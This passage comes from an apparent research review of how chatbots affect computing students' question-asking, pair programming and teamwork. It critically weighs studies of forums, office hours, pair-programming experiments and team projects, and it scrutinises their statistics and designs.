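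They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, treating each as a launch date. A sound comparison should find no effect at these dates, but posting trends in some groups of communities had been diverging for years. After ChatGPT's launch, communities for casual curiosity, such as one where users ask for simple explanations, lost 18.3% of their posts relative to hobby communities. The average loss across the earlier dates was almost the same, so the drop is not strong evidence of displacement by ChatGPT.

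A department with ten years of forum records could run the same check on its own courses. If posts per student often halved from one year to the next before 2022, another halving in 2024 would be weak evidence that chatbots had an effect. A control group would be harder to find because chatbots can now help with nearly every course a university teaches.

The two Reddit studies are weak evidence about classmates, because people on Reddit mostly ask strangers, and a student can stop asking the person beside her without changing anything online. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison ends six months after the launch, when far fewer people used chatbots than now. They found that the share of AI-written posts rose by only two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. But their detectors were much less reliable on replies and often missed text from newer models, so a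 chatbot's answer pasted into a course forum would also be hard to spot.

### What instructors have noticed

Instructors' own reports are more dramatic than any of these studies. In the blog post *Students Aren't Asking for Help Anymore. That Could Be a Good Thing*, an instructor passes on a colleague's figures from a course's Ed forum. Discussion threads fell by 48%, comments by 44% and page views by 65%. Since page views also fell, students had not simply switched from posting to reading. Comments per thread hardly changed, which suggests that the questions students still posted got about as much discussion as before.

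Sanjay Madhav of the University of Southern California told the Daily Trojan, the student newspaper, that 10 to 15 students used to come to his weekly office hours for help with the harder assignments, and that now at most one or two do. He blames ChatGPT, and says that working through problems together was one of the ways he got to know his students.

*A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) reports that office-hour visits fell from about six a week in 2022 to about three a quarter in 2023. But the instructor had also stopped hiring tutors, because he wanted students to practise asking ChatGPT, and had built this practice into their homework. A course at UC Berkeley gave students its own assistant, 61A Bot, and *Oversight in Action* (2024) cites a report that forum posts then fell notably while students finished their homework faster.

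Other instructors saw less change. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) includes comments from instructors who gave their classes a chatbot. One noticed far fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits to office hours. Another heard from teaching assistants that attendance was about the same as in earlier years. The trial assigned the chatbots at random, but these comments are based on what instructors remembered of earlier classes.

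Six of the 13 computing instructors interviewed by Gu and colleagues reported fewer visits to office hours. Reports like these are useful because they come from different universities and mostly agree. They are a poor guide to the size of the change, since newspapers are more likely to quote an instructor whose office hours have emptied than one who has seen no change. Ko and Stephens-Martinez's records, which show use of a course's own help falling in some courses but not in others, are probably more typical.

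### Whether fewer questions are a loss

Some of the questions students no longer ask may have had little educational value. The instructor who wrote the blog post gave students old exams, lecture transcripts and permission to use chatbots. Just as many came to office hours as before, and they asked deeper questions than earlier students, who had often wanted to know how to get their code to compile. The drop in emails about logistics is even less of a concern, since students learn little from asking when homework is due.

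Programmers outside universities show a similar pattern. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) analysed about six million posts on Stack Overflow, a public site for programming questions, from mid-2021 to mid-2023. The number of questions fell by about 16% from the first year to the second. After ChatGPT's launch, questions grew slightly longer and more difficult than earlier trends would predict. Six months on, question length had risen by 0.06 standard deviations, and the difficulty of Java questions, estimated with a machine-learning model, had risen by 0.11.

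The average difficulty of questions can also rise while students ask fewer hard ones. Suppose a forum used to get 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and now gets 20 easy ones and 30 hard ones. The share of hard questions has risen from 40% to 60%, so the discussion would seem deeper to any teacher reading it, but the number of hard questions has fallen by a quarter. To show that only routine questions have gone, a researcher would have to find that the number of hard questions per student held steady.

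Some instructors have seen questions become shallower. One instructor interviewed by Gu and colleagues reported fewer posts and visits, but also that "students coming to office hours with code they cannot explain is up". Another said that a student who has handed a whole assignment to a chatbot may not know what to ask when it goes wrong. The blog post's instructor also noticed that some assignments had become too easy to finish without understanding them. The same office hours may well include students who are better prepared because a chatbot fixed small errors in their own code and students who are worse prepared because it wrote the code for them.

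Lower attendance at office hours has also coincided with more failures at UC Berkeley. The College Fix's *Number of students failing UC Berkeley computer science engineering classes soars* quotes two instructors who used to have full office hours and now see very few students. The rise in failures may mean that chatbots have replaced more than unnecessary questions, but poor preparation could also explain it. Both instructors signed a letter asking the university to bring back admission tests, mainly because students arrive unprepared in mathematics.

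Whether losing routine questions does harm also depends on which skill students are learning. A chatbot's quick answer about a missing bracket may be as good as a person's for learning to program. But easy questions may be more useful than hard ones for learning to communicate, because other beginners can answer them. A first-year student can tell a classmate why a loop stops one item early, and get some practice at explaining. If the only questions left on the forum are about the design of a whole program, the teaching assistants will answer most of them.

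## Pair programming with a person, a chatbot or both

Pair programming requires students to interact because the teacher assigns two of them to work on one program, whereas they use forums and office hours only if they decide to ask for help. Researchers can also experiment with pair programming fairly easily by replacing one student with a chatbot or giving the pair a chatbot.

Such experiments can test whether the work improves, whether the partners talk less while doing it, or whether students later work less well with a new human partner. Most test only the first.

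### What a human partner adds

Suppose Leila and Tom have to write a function that finds the longest word in a list. Leila types first, and says she will start with the first word and compare the others with it. Tom asks what happens if the list is empty, which she had not considered. After ten minutes they swap. Tom loses track of what the loop is doing, and Leila has to notice this, work out what he has misunderstood and explain it without taking over the keyboard.

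A chatbot would also have caught the empty list, and Leila could have typed out her reasoning for it to criticise. But she could instead have pasted in the exercise and got back a finished function without explaining her reasoning. She would also have had no confused partner to help.

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) quotes a student who found it easier to explain his thoughts to a partner than to an AI. With the AI, he said, "I would just ask AI to, again, just solve it." Another student said her partner caught mistakes she "didn't even think twice about".

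A partner's confusion can also be tiresome. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?*, quote an experienced student who felt that early in the semester their partner was just "interrupting my traditional problem solving routine". Another found it stressful to watch a partner work slowly, and a weaker student struggled to keep up. Students who work with a chatbot instead avoid this stress but don't get practice in handling it. Kiesler and colleagues expect work with AI agents to lack the "emotional stakes" of work with people, and think this could be good or bad depending on the situation.

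### A semester with all three arrangements

Lyu and colleagues studied 39 undergraduates, 30 of them in their final year, in an advanced web development course in autumn 2024. Nearly all had used ChatGPT, but 33 had never tried pair programming. They first did three assignments alone without AI, to get used to the course. Over the next three in-class assignments, each student worked once with a human partner, once with a human partner and chatbots, and once alone with chatbots, in random order. They then repeated all three arrangements. Partners came from the student's own project group, and some "pairs" had three people.

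An automatic grader marked the code by running it. The median score was 60 for pairs with chatbots, 47.14 for pairs without and 33.33 for individuals with chatbots. The scores differed significantly overall (χ² = 6.69, p < 0.05), but the only significant pairwise difference was between pairs with chatbots and individuals with chatbots. The study therefore shows that a human partner helped students who had chatbots, but not that chatbots helped students who had a human partner, or that a person is a better partner than a chatbot.

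The test also treated all the scores as independent, although each student contributed several and partners' scores were probably similar. The chatbots of late 2024 often failed at this work. They could not handle the syntax of a newly updated web framework used in one assignment, and one student had to switch Copilot off. A student working alone with a current chatbot would probably do much better, which could shrink the advantage of having a partner.

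Students' attitudes to chatbots improved. Between the first and midterm surveys, they agreed more that chatbots program well and give good answers, and by the final survey more of them saw chatbots as part of their routine. Their belief that chatbots help them develop programming skills barely changed. The study had no comparison group without chatbots, so the improvement may have come from free access to paid models as much as from working with them as partners. The last survey was also part of the final exam, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teacher wanted.

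In the surveys, students rated how well they had collaborated with the chatbots and with their human partners. Lyu and colleagues used these ratings to predict how students would rank four ways of working in future, including alone without AI. Students who rated their collaboration with chatbots one point higher had about ten times the odds of giving a better rank to working alone with a chatbot (β = 2.319, p < 0.05), and about a seventh of the odds of giving a better rank to working with a human partner and no chatbot (β = −1.936, p < 0.01). These figures are rough because there were so few students, and the standard error implies that the tenfold figure could be anywhere from about two to forty.

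If students act on these preferences, those who get on best with chatbots will be the first to give up human partners when a course lets them choose. But the preference may have come before they got on well with the chatbot, since a student who already disliked group work has a reason to rate the chatbot highly.

In their weekly reports, students said they expected chatbots to explain syntax and basic concepts, and people to exchange ideas and help with hard problems. Having both particularly suited pairs of beginners. One student said that without AI, two beginners "would just end up having to ask the professor and the TA".

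Chatbots also changed how partners shared the work. In one team, one student wrote code while the other looked things up on a separate laptop. In another, one partner used a chatbot and the other used Copilot. A student found it harder to cooperate when using AI because of "more individual conversation with AI". This suggests that partners may talk to each other less, but Lyu and colleagues did not record their conversations.

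### Better scores and less effort

*The impact of AI-assisted pair programming on student motivation, programming anxiety* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, which compared students who worked alone, with another student or with an AI. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign students to the groups fully at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. According to *Pair Programming with AI* (Smith, 2026), a systematic review, the study had 234 students, and those paired with an AI did best on programming tasks. Those paired with another student reported more collaboration and a stronger sense of another person's presence, which is to be expected because only they worked with another person.

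Smith found ten studies with a total of 532 participants, 44% of whom were in the study by Fan and colleagues. Overall, she concluded that AI partners were associated with positive learning outcomes but less social connection. Her summary table wrongly credits the highest scores in the study by Lyu and colleagues to "student-AI pairs", when they belonged to two students working with chatbots.

In another study in the review, *Pair Programming in Programming Courses in the Era of Generative AI*, 12 university students reported less engagement and empathy with an AI partner and preferred their peers. But they all worked with the AI in the first half of the semester and with both each other and the AI in the second. By then they knew more programming and probably knew each other better, and either could explain the preference.

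Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Forgettable*, properly varied the order of the human and chatbot sessions and added a test a week later. They paired up 22 students who had novice or intermediate Python skills and didn't know their partners. Each student spent 20 minutes on short Python tasks with the human partner and 20 minutes on similar tasks with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. Scores combined the number of tasks finished with the time left over.

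Students averaged about 74 points out of 100 with a person and 88 with Copilot, a large difference of 0.99 SD. They also reported much less mental effort with Copilot, but felt more positive and more energised after working with a person. One participant said they discussed strategies and compared options with their human partner before writing anything, whereas with Copilot "I just copy-and-pasted the PDF".

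A week later, each student repeated all the tasks alone, without Copilot. They scored 4.79 points lower on the tasks they had first done with Copilot, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.397). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points lower to 7 points higher.

Gardella and colleagues also report that scores fell 18.88 points further between the two sessions for the Copilot tasks than for the others (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). This sounds like faster forgetting, but it is mostly arithmetic:

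14.09 (Copilot's advantage in the first session) + 4.79 (its disadvantage in the retest) = 18.88

About three quarters of the larger fall came from students no longer having Copilot's help, so the retest is weak evidence that they learned less with Copilot. The stronger student in each pair may have learned slightly more from working with the weaker one than from working with Copilot (a difference of 3.40 points, again p = 0.054 after correction). Explaining things to a partner could produce this difference, but there were only 11 such students.

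### Social pressure

A human partner can also judge a student, who may find this unpleasant or useful. In *Outcomes, Perceptions, and Interaction Strategies of Novice Programmers Studying with ChatGPT*, Penney, Acharya and colleagues (2025) analysed what 20 novices typed to ChatGPT or a human tutor. Asking ChatGPT made students less anxious, but they sent it short prompts and seldom refined them, while students with a human tutor gave more context about what they needed.

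So the students who felt less pressure also put less work into making themselves understood. That work is part of communicating well, but it is unnecessary when a chatbot gives a long, helpful reply to a vague question. Students may also have given the tutors more context because the tutors asked for it. The tutors were experts on text chat whom the students could not see or hear, so the experiment is weak evidence about two beginners sharing a screen.

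Pressure from a fellow student can do harm too. One participant in the experiment by Gardella and colleagues felt rushed by a partner who read and answered faster, and was relieved that with Copilot the "fear of human judgment was removed". The researchers suspect that such pressure makes some weaker students pretend to understand. Students who do this get little practice in admitting that they are lost, which is one of the more useful skills in a team.

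Daryanto and colleagues found a benefit to pairing students, who took less of their code straight from the AI than students working alone with it. The estimated share was 23.1% for students working alone with the AI, 1.4% when two students shared an AI and 1.2% when each of two partners had one. The 23.1% estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4.4% to 66.5%. One participant did not want to be "looked down upon by being reliant on AI".

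Embarrassment is probably not the whole explanation. Students felt much more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when they shared an AI with a partner (6.05 out of 7) than when they worked alone with it (2.80). When each partner had a separate AI, the rating was 2.60, yet these students copied as little as those who shared one. They may have needed less code from the AI because they were getting ideas from each other.

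### How much partners talk

Daryanto and colleagues also recorded and coded what students said. The 20 computing students took part remotely, in ten pairs whose members already knew each other. Each student did three 17-minute tasks: one with their partner and a shared AI, one with their partner while each had a personal AI, and one alone with an AI. The AI prioritized hints over full solutions and could offer help unprompted after five seconds of silence. Students completed about the same number of subtasks in each arrangement.

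Students seem to have spoken roughly two to four times as much with a partner as they did alone. There were on average 144.3 utterances when pairs shared an AI, 133.6 when partners had personal AIs and 35.9 when students worked alone. The first two averages seem to cover two speakers, because the published percentages for the types of utterance fit totals of 1,443, 1,336 and 359, which are ten times the averages, and there were ten pairs. Each student would therefore have spoken about 70 times when working with a partner. Working alone, each spoke about 36 times if the researchers coded ten individual students, or 18 times if they added partners' separate sessions together.

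Students talked more when they had a partner, and what they said also changed. Working alone, they mostly asked the AI for information (35% of utterances) or proposed and thought through code, and they never gave a reason for a proposal. With a partner, they gave reasons for proposals 77 times when they shared an AI and 35 times when each had a personal one.

The gap between 77 and 35 may matter more than the totals, because students who program together today usually each have their own chatbot. These pairs may talk nearly as much but explain themselves half as often. One participant said that when partners used AI separately, it was "not like working towards the shared goal". With only ten pairs, though, two or three talkative ones could account for the gap.

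The experiment does not show whether adding a chatbot makes partners talk less, because every pair used one. Daryanto and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they left out pairs without a chatbot because AI is now a normal part of programming. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to design a better tool, but finding out whether partners talk less requires recordings of human pairs both with and without a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues and Gardella and colleagues both had human pairs without AI, but neither group analysed the pairs' talk.

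Such a study would need many pairs, because some talk far more than others. In *Analyzing Middle School Students' Dialogue and Behaviors during Collaborative AI Chatbot Development* (2026), each of 47 pairs of pupils produced between 174 and 1,514 utterances while building chatbots, with an average of 702 and a standard deviation of 294. If university students vary as much, a 20% drop in utterances would be about 0.48 standard deviations, and a researcher comparing separate groups would need roughly 70 pairs in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Recording the same pairs with and without a chatbot should require fewer pairs.

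Counting conversations would also show little about how well partners work together. In *Collaborative dialogue patterns of pair programming and their impact on programming self‐efficacy*, Tan, Wu and Ma recorded 46 postgraduates and sorted their conversations into four patterns instead of only counting them.

*Enhancing Programming Pair Workshops* (Petersson, 2025) describes workshops in which generative AI made it easier for information systems students to start discussing the work with each other. This is plausible for beginners, since two people who are both stuck have little to say until a person or a chatbot suggests a next step. But the paper covers only one teacher's workshops and has no comparison group. Petersson adds that bringing in AI can also worsen students' view of the activity.

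### Working with someone new afterwards

None of these experiments tested whether students who had worked with a chatbot were later worse at working with a new human partner, and none of the findings Smith lists for her ten studies are about this.

Gardella and colleagues came closest to measuring interaction skill, because they brought students back a week later to work without Copilot. They could have measured it by also giving each student an unfamiliar partner and recording the conversation. They would probably have found no effect, since 20 minutes with Copilot is unlikely to change how anyone deals with people.

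A whole semester of working with chatbots might have a lasting effect on students' skill at working with people, but the course that Lyu and colleagues studied could not have revealed it. Every student went through all three arrangements twice, so they all had about the same amount of practice with other people. This design is good for comparing scores, because each student serves as their own control. To detect a lasting effect on skill, a study would need some students to work mainly with chatbots and others mainly with people. Fan and colleagues did have separate groups, and could have tested for this effect by giving everyone a new human partner at the end.

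The result of such a test is hard to guess. Students who had worked with a chatbot might explain code worse because they had practised less, or better if the chatbot had taught them more, since it is difficult to explain a program without understanding it.

One pair in the study by Daryanto and colleagues gives a small reason for concern. They said little to each other, and 56% of their final code came from the AI. One of them explained that they were "so habituated to use AI rather than talking to a human". But they may just have been quiet people, and nobody had recorded them working together before they started using chatbots.

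## Team projects with and without chatbots

Students who program in pairs share a screen and can hardly avoid talking. In a team project, students do much of the work apart over several weeks. They have to agree on who builds what, tell each other when plans change and deal with anyone who does too little. Team projects therefore give students more kinds of practice in working with others than forums or lab sessions do, but also more chances to skip that practice.

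*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Salomon and colleagues of a course in which teams built three versions of a system with unrestricted access to AI. The study surveyed 349 students and interviewed 24 of them. Students turned to AI before asking their teammates, and collaborated less directly as a result. AI use appears to have displaced some direct collaboration, which might seem unlikely in team projects because teammates usually share a mark and so have a reason to answer each other's questions.

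Researchers would need teams that don't use chatbots for a comparison, but such teams are now rare, as are individual students who don't use them. Cassee and colleagues cite a survey of 150 students in 18 teams working on capstone projects, the large projects at the end of many degrees. Nearly all of these students used AI by choice.

### A comparison with nine students

*ChatGPT in Programming Education* (Stoyanova, Stoyanova-Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared teamwork with and without ChatGPT at Plovdiv University in Bulgaria. The researchers first surveyed 56 third-year engineering students, who took no part in that comparison, about how often and why they used ChatGPT. Frequency of use had no statistically significant link with final grades, although stronger students tended to use ChatGPT less and weaker ones relied on it more for support.

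That comparison involved nine first-year students in two groups, who built desktop applications with and without ChatGPT. The groups worked under the two conditions in opposite orders (a counterbalanced design), which helps to keep the effects of growing experience and familiarity from being mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT.

Students using ChatGPT finished sooner and coded more efficiently, but they were also less creative, relied more on ready-made solutions, wrote less readable code and engaged less with each other. The study's design gives little support for the finding on engagement, which is the one that matters for this report.

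One problem is that there were so few teams that even a perfectly consistent result could easily be luck. When conversation in a team declines, everyone in it talks less, so it makes more sense to count teams than students. Nine students can form at most four teams. If ChatGPT made no difference, each team would be about as likely to talk more with it as less, and all four would talk less one time in 16. If each of the two groups worked as a single team, both would talk less one time in four.

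Counterbalancing also does not remove carryover effects. A group that starts with ChatGPT may get used to working quietly and stay quiet in the next project, which would hide some of the harm. A group that starts without it may have settled how to divide the work by the time it gets ChatGPT, and so have less to discuss. Nobody could tell these possibilities apart with only two groups.

The finding that engagement fell probably rests on what students said in focus groups, in which several students answer questions together. The researchers also assessed the finished projects, but a finished program does not show how much its makers talked. Focus groups are useful for learning what students noticed, though one confident member can persuade the others that they all worked more separately than usual.

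Students who finish sooner have less time to talk. Suppose a team makes 180 remarks in 90 minutes without ChatGPT, and 120 remarks in 60 minutes with it. Its members talk a third less in total, but at the same rate of two remarks a minute. Whether this is a loss depends on how they use the half hour they saved, and on whether the missing remarks were about the design or about routine matters such as where to find a menu.

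A fall in engagement is plausible and would fit what Salomon and colleagues heard from a much larger group. But a sample of nine students cannot establish it or show whether anyone became worse at working in a team.

### How being in a team changes chatbot use

A larger study, *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026), compared students' chatbot use when working alone and in teams. It followed 96 of the 140 students in an advanced data analytics course at a US university. The students did three assignments alone and completed three stages of a team project with the same teammates throughout. After each assignment and project stage, they filled in a short survey about whether they had used a chatbot, how they had prompted it and how they had checked its output.

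| Deadline | Work | Alone or in a team | Used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Analysing election results | Alone | 82.3% |
| 24 October | Finding groups in census data | Alone | 85.4% |
| 24 October | Choosing a topic, questions and data sources | Team | 39.6% |
| 7 November | Collecting, cleaning and exploring the data | Team | 75.0% |
| 14 November | Analysing the language of online reviews | Alone | 84.4% |
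| 3 December | Final analysis, report and presentation | Team | 78.1% |

The fall to 39.6% could have come from students having teammates to talk to, from the first team task involving no coding, or from both. Students choosing a research question have no error messages to paste into a chatbot. No students planned a project alone, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

The two later stages involved coding, and the difference there was much smaller. Chatbot use was 9 and 6 percentage points below the individual average of 84%, or about nine and six students. The one task without code accounts for about three quarters of the total difference between individual and team assignments.

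That task also affects the count of students who gave up chatbots in teams. Nizamani and colleagues classed 95 students as users or non-users by what they mostly did, once for individual work and once for team work. Sixty-seven were users in both and seven in neither. Eighteen (18.9%) were users when working alone but non-users in teams, and three (3.2%) were the reverse. According to the paper's abstract, the 18 stopped "entirely" in teams, but by this definition some of them may have used a chatbot for one of the three stages. A student who didn't need a chatbot to choose a topic would count as a non-user after going without one at just one other stage.

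Students also tested AI-written code less in teams. Among those who used a chatbot, 59.5% ran tests on this code when working alone and 20.5% did so in teams. The lack of coding in the first team task explains very little of this difference. Only 38 students used a chatbot for that task, and five of them reported running tests. Excluding that task would raise the team figure only to about 22%.

Nizamani and colleagues suggest that students in a team each assume someone else will catch the errors. They may be right, and that would be a failure of teamwork, but the same figure could also come from good teamwork. If a team of five agrees that one member will test everything, only 20% of its members will report running tests, even though all the code is tested. The survey can't show which happened because it covered what each student did, not what the team did.

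The size of the fall is also uncertain because of how students answered. They could tick several methods of checking. On individual assignments, 69.9% of them ticked manual reasoning, which made up 42.4% of all ticks, so each student ticked about 1.65 methods on average. The number of ticks in all six surveys follows from two published statistics, χ² and Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two things are associated. When a table compares two groups, V² = χ²/N, so:

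N = 92.99 ÷ 0.357² ≈ 730

About 460 of these ticks came from the individual assignments. The other 270 or so came from roughly 280 completed surveys in the team stages, an average of about one tick per survey. Students may have used fewer methods in teams, but an average so close to one could also mean that the team surveys recorded only one answer. In that case, a student who read through the code and also ran tests would have had to choose between them, and part of the fall in testing would be due to the form.

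The surveys also depend on honest answers. Hamilton and colleagues found that many students hide their chatbot use from classmates. Some may have been less willing to report it after team work, even though their teammates could not see the answers. Nizamani and colleagues argue that dishonest answers would probably make the true differences larger than the reported ones. For chatbot use, the true difference seems more likely to be smaller, because if students hid their use especially in teams, the reported drop was larger than the real one.

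These findings concern how teamwork affects chatbot use. The study has no evidence on whether chatbots make students worse at teamwork, because the researchers did not record how teams communicated or compare teams that had chatbots with teams that did not. It does suggest that students who rely on chatbots when working alone do not always keep the same habit in a team. On average, they wrote 3.31 prompts per individual assignment, 0.81 for the first team task and 2.96 for the last. In teams, they may have asked teammates some questions instead of the chatbot. They may also have needed fewer prompts because a teammate was doing that part of the work.

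### Code that its author cannot explain

For *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects*, Kharrufa, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 39 second-year students at a UK university and interviewed eight of them. The students had just finished a seven-week team project, during which they took no other course. Their teachers allowed them to use AI to write code but not to write the assessed report.

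One student, who managed his team's code, said that some members generated code without fully understanding it and handed it over "like a black box", leaving him to debug it. Another, who did not know that teammates were using AI, could not make sense of the mistakes in their code and "spent hours fixing code that was written by AI".

Besides the hours, the team loses a conversation. Normally, a student who finds a strange line in a teammate's code can ask why it is there. The teammate has to remember the reason and explain it, and the two may find that they understood the task differently. If a chatbot wrote the line and the teammate never thought about it, the teammate has no reasoning to recall. The student who asked will probably fix the line alone or paste it into another chatbot.

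The students in this study used early versions of ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google Bard, which made many mistakes. Current chatbots make far fewer, so teammates should spend less time fixing code. But they also have less reason to ask the author about code that works, and they may not discover that the author cannot explain it until the team has to change it.

Cassee and colleagues describe how this can happen to students who are close to graduating. They ran surveys and focus groups with 43 students who had used AI throughout a semester-long software architecture project, in teams of four or five. Some students gradually left both design decisions and code to the AI, until they were stuck with a program they could not understand and needed the AI even more. Others kept control by making the AI work in small steps they could test, editing its plans before it wrote code, and asking it to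 explain the result. These students would have been able to tell a teammate at least something about their work, though the researchers were studying how students experienced AI and did not test how well they explained their work.

Some effects on the teams were good. In the study by Kharrufa and colleagues, one student thought that AI narrowed the gap between teammates with very different skills, because someone with little experience of a tool could now contribute a lot. The project manager who complained about black boxes also said that AI kept his team calm. Another student said that it left more time for documentation and "team skills". A weaker student who would otherwise stay silent in meetings gets more practice with other people if chatbots let them take part.

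Some students also described needing their teammates less. One thought it useful to paste a design document into ChatGPT instead of always asking a teammate to review it. Another recalled that his team was disheartened to learn that one member was not going to do anything, but felt better after seeing what the AI could do: "So we don't really need them."

That reaction was reasonable and probably saved the project. It also spared the team an awkward conversation with the member who was doing nothing. But students will meet colleagues like this at work, and a team project is one of the few places in a degree where they can practise having such conversations. The missing teammate lost more than the rest of the team, since nobody had much reason to bring him back.

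These accounts come from volunteers, and every team could use AI. Students complained about teammates' bad code and absences long before chatbots, so the study cannot show whether either problem has become more common.

### Not knowing how a teammate works

Teammates often have a poor idea of how the others use AI. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 pairs in an introductory programming course for students of other subjects. Each pair spent a month writing a computer game, mostly remotely, and most partners already knew each other. Three times during the project, students estimated what percentage of their own programming involved AI and what percentage of their partner's did.

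The researchers used these estimates to see whether partners agreed on which of them relied on AI more. If Ida thinks she uses it more than Jonas, and Jonas thinks he uses it more than Ida, they disagree, whatever the true figures are. By this measure, 24% of pairs disagreed substantially at the start and 14% at the end. Over the month, about half the pairs moved closer to agreement, but a quarter moved further from it, even though they programmed side by side in supervised sessions.

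Students mostly seemed to assume that their partners worked as they did. When they guessed which tasks a partner used AI for, their guesses closely matched their own habits (a median correlation of 0.73). After the researchers controlled for this assumption, the correlation between the guesses and what partners reported was only 0.16 midway through the project and 0.23 near the end. Midway through, students also underestimated how often their partners had AI write a whole feature, which is probably the use a teammate most needs to know about.

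Pairs that disagreed more at the start tended to get lower project scores (ρ = −0.20, p = 0.03). The link was strongest in pairs that had done badly on an earlier programming test. For pairs one standard deviation below average on that test, a disagreement just large enough to count as substantial went with a score about three points lower, a fair amount given that the standard deviation of scores in the course was 5.1 points. For pairs one standard deviation above average, the same disagreement went with almost no difference in score.

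Graf and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that telling a partner about one's AI use improves the project. Poor communication may explain both the disagreement about AI use and the lower scores, since two people who hardly speak will know little about each other's habits and will probably also write a worse game. Later disagreement had no significant link with scores, which is odd if knowing about a partner's AI use helps. The researchers' explanation is that wrong beliefs do the most damage early, when partners divide up the work. Both explanations may be partly right, and neither depends on AI having made anyone a worse communicator.

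In larger teams, using chatbots can make members' work harder to fit together. *How Do Software Engineering Students Use Generative AI in Real-World Capstone Projects?* (2026) points out that teammates may use different chatbots or prompting styles, and end up with inconsistent terms, a drifting design and the same misunderstanding in several places. Similar problems could arise if the builders of a booking website each asked a chatbot how the database stores dates. The study suggests having one member coordinate AI use, which is one of several agreements a team could make.

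### What students think misuse harms

Few students put teamwork first when they consider the harm AI can do. *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 undergraduates from many countries, recruited mainly through a research platform and screened for experience with AI in coursework. Students could select any number of six areas of software engineering education as those most affected by inappropriate or unclear use of AI.

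Programming came first, with 80 students, followed by testing and debugging (63), documentation (55), assessments of individual skill (54) and system design (38). Project management and teamwork came last, with 37 students, or 31.9%.

About a third of these students (37) chose the combined option "teamwork and project management" as one of the areas most affected. The others may also have thought teamwork was affected, since the question asked only for the most affected areas. Not all of the 37 were worried about communication. The two comments that de Souza Santos and colleagues quote under this option are about time management and being unable to do one's assigned tasks at work, and neither mentions talking to anyone.

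Students may also notice some losses more easily than others. A student who cannot write a loop finds out immediately in an exam, but one who has become worse at listening may never be told, particularly by teammates who also prefer to ask a chatbot. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence that teamwork is unharmed, just as the 37 ticks are weak evidence that it is harmed.

The students' own accounts are more informative about why misuse happens in teams. Thirty-eight students had used AI in group or capstone projects in ways that probably broke the rules. One had it write most of the code because he was "the only one doing work". His teammates had already left the work to him, so the chatbot can hardly have caused the team's breakdown, although it did make the breakdown easier to live with. Another student said that classmates who use AI for their assignments come to him for help debugging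 code they plainly don't understand at all. They still ask a person for help, but they cannot tell him what the program is meant to do.

### How a team score can hide a member who has not learned

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 721 enrolments in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University, taken almost entirely by graduate students. The records cover five semesters before ChatGPT's release and five after it.

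The researchers examined one individual task, which had barely changed in that time. Students had to find the most influential users in a set of Twitter data and could submit their code to an automatic grader as often as they liked. In nearly every semester, almost all of them ended with full marks. But between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, the average number of lines that students changed between submissions almost tripled, and the improvement in score per submission fell.

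Zhang and colleagues think chatbots are the cause, because they often rewrite code they weren't asked to change. However, the course banned AI for individual projects, and the researchers could not observe whether students obeyed. Some students might also have copied solutions from earlier semesters.

The course also included a project in which teams of two or three spent ten weeks building a web service. Median team scores varied between 150 and 200 out of 235 before spring 2023 and have stayed at around 200 since. Over the same period, the average score for individual projects fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues see a growing gap between what students can do alone and what their teams achieve. They suspect that competent, committed students now find it easier to carry their teams by using a chatbot as an unofficial extra member.

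Suppose three students have 100 hours each to build a web service that takes 300 hours of competent work. Noor and Sam know what they are doing and complete 100 hours' worth each. Pavel has learned little and completes only 20. The team finishes 220 of the 300 hours, or 73%, so all three students lose marks. This gives his teammates a reason to teach him and the teacher a reason to ask what went wrong.

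If chatbots let Noor and Sam work one and a half times as fast, the two of them can finish all 300 hours' worth of work. The team then gets full marks whatever Pavel does, so its higher score no longer gives any information about him. He may also learn less than before, because his teammates don't need him to learn anything.

Pavel could also hide by handing in a chatbot-generated third of the service. If it works, he looks like a full member of the team. He may even come to every meeting and talk a lot about deadlines. His score would be the same in both cases, although he practised working with people in only one of them.

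A team's score is a poor measure of its teamwork. Three students who divide the work in the first week and never speak again can score very well if their parts fit together. A team that spends a month in useful arguments about its design may run out of time and score poorly. Changes in scores, including the rise since 2023, therefore do not show whether teamwork has improved or declined.

It is less clear that this happened at Carnegie Mellon. Zhang and colleagues say that the rise in team scores may not be a real trend. The unusually low scores in the first semester came during a COVID lockdown, when students were not used to working together remotely, so some of the later improvement may be recovery from the pandemic. The individual scores are also hard to interpret. The median was about 60 out of a possible 63.7, so good students could not score much higher than average ones. Students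 also did these projects at home, so if many of them broke the ban on AI, their true ability could have fallen much further than their scores.

Individual and team scores had a correlation of 0.24. If a team's score were the average ability of three students whose abilities were unrelated, each student's ability would have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the team's score. The observed correlation is lower, which fits the idea that team scores are a poor measure of individual ability. But scores crowded near the maximum also lower a correlation, and the researchers calculated this one across all ten semesters. To show that team scores have become less informative, they would have to calculate it separately for the semesters before and after ChatGPT.

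Zhang and colleagues found that before ChatGPT, students who changed many lines between submissions on the individual task tended to be in teams with lower scores. This link disappeared after ChatGPT. Strong teammates with chatbots may now make up for weak ones. Or, as the researchers point out, large changes may have stopped being a sign of weakness once chatbots made them common.

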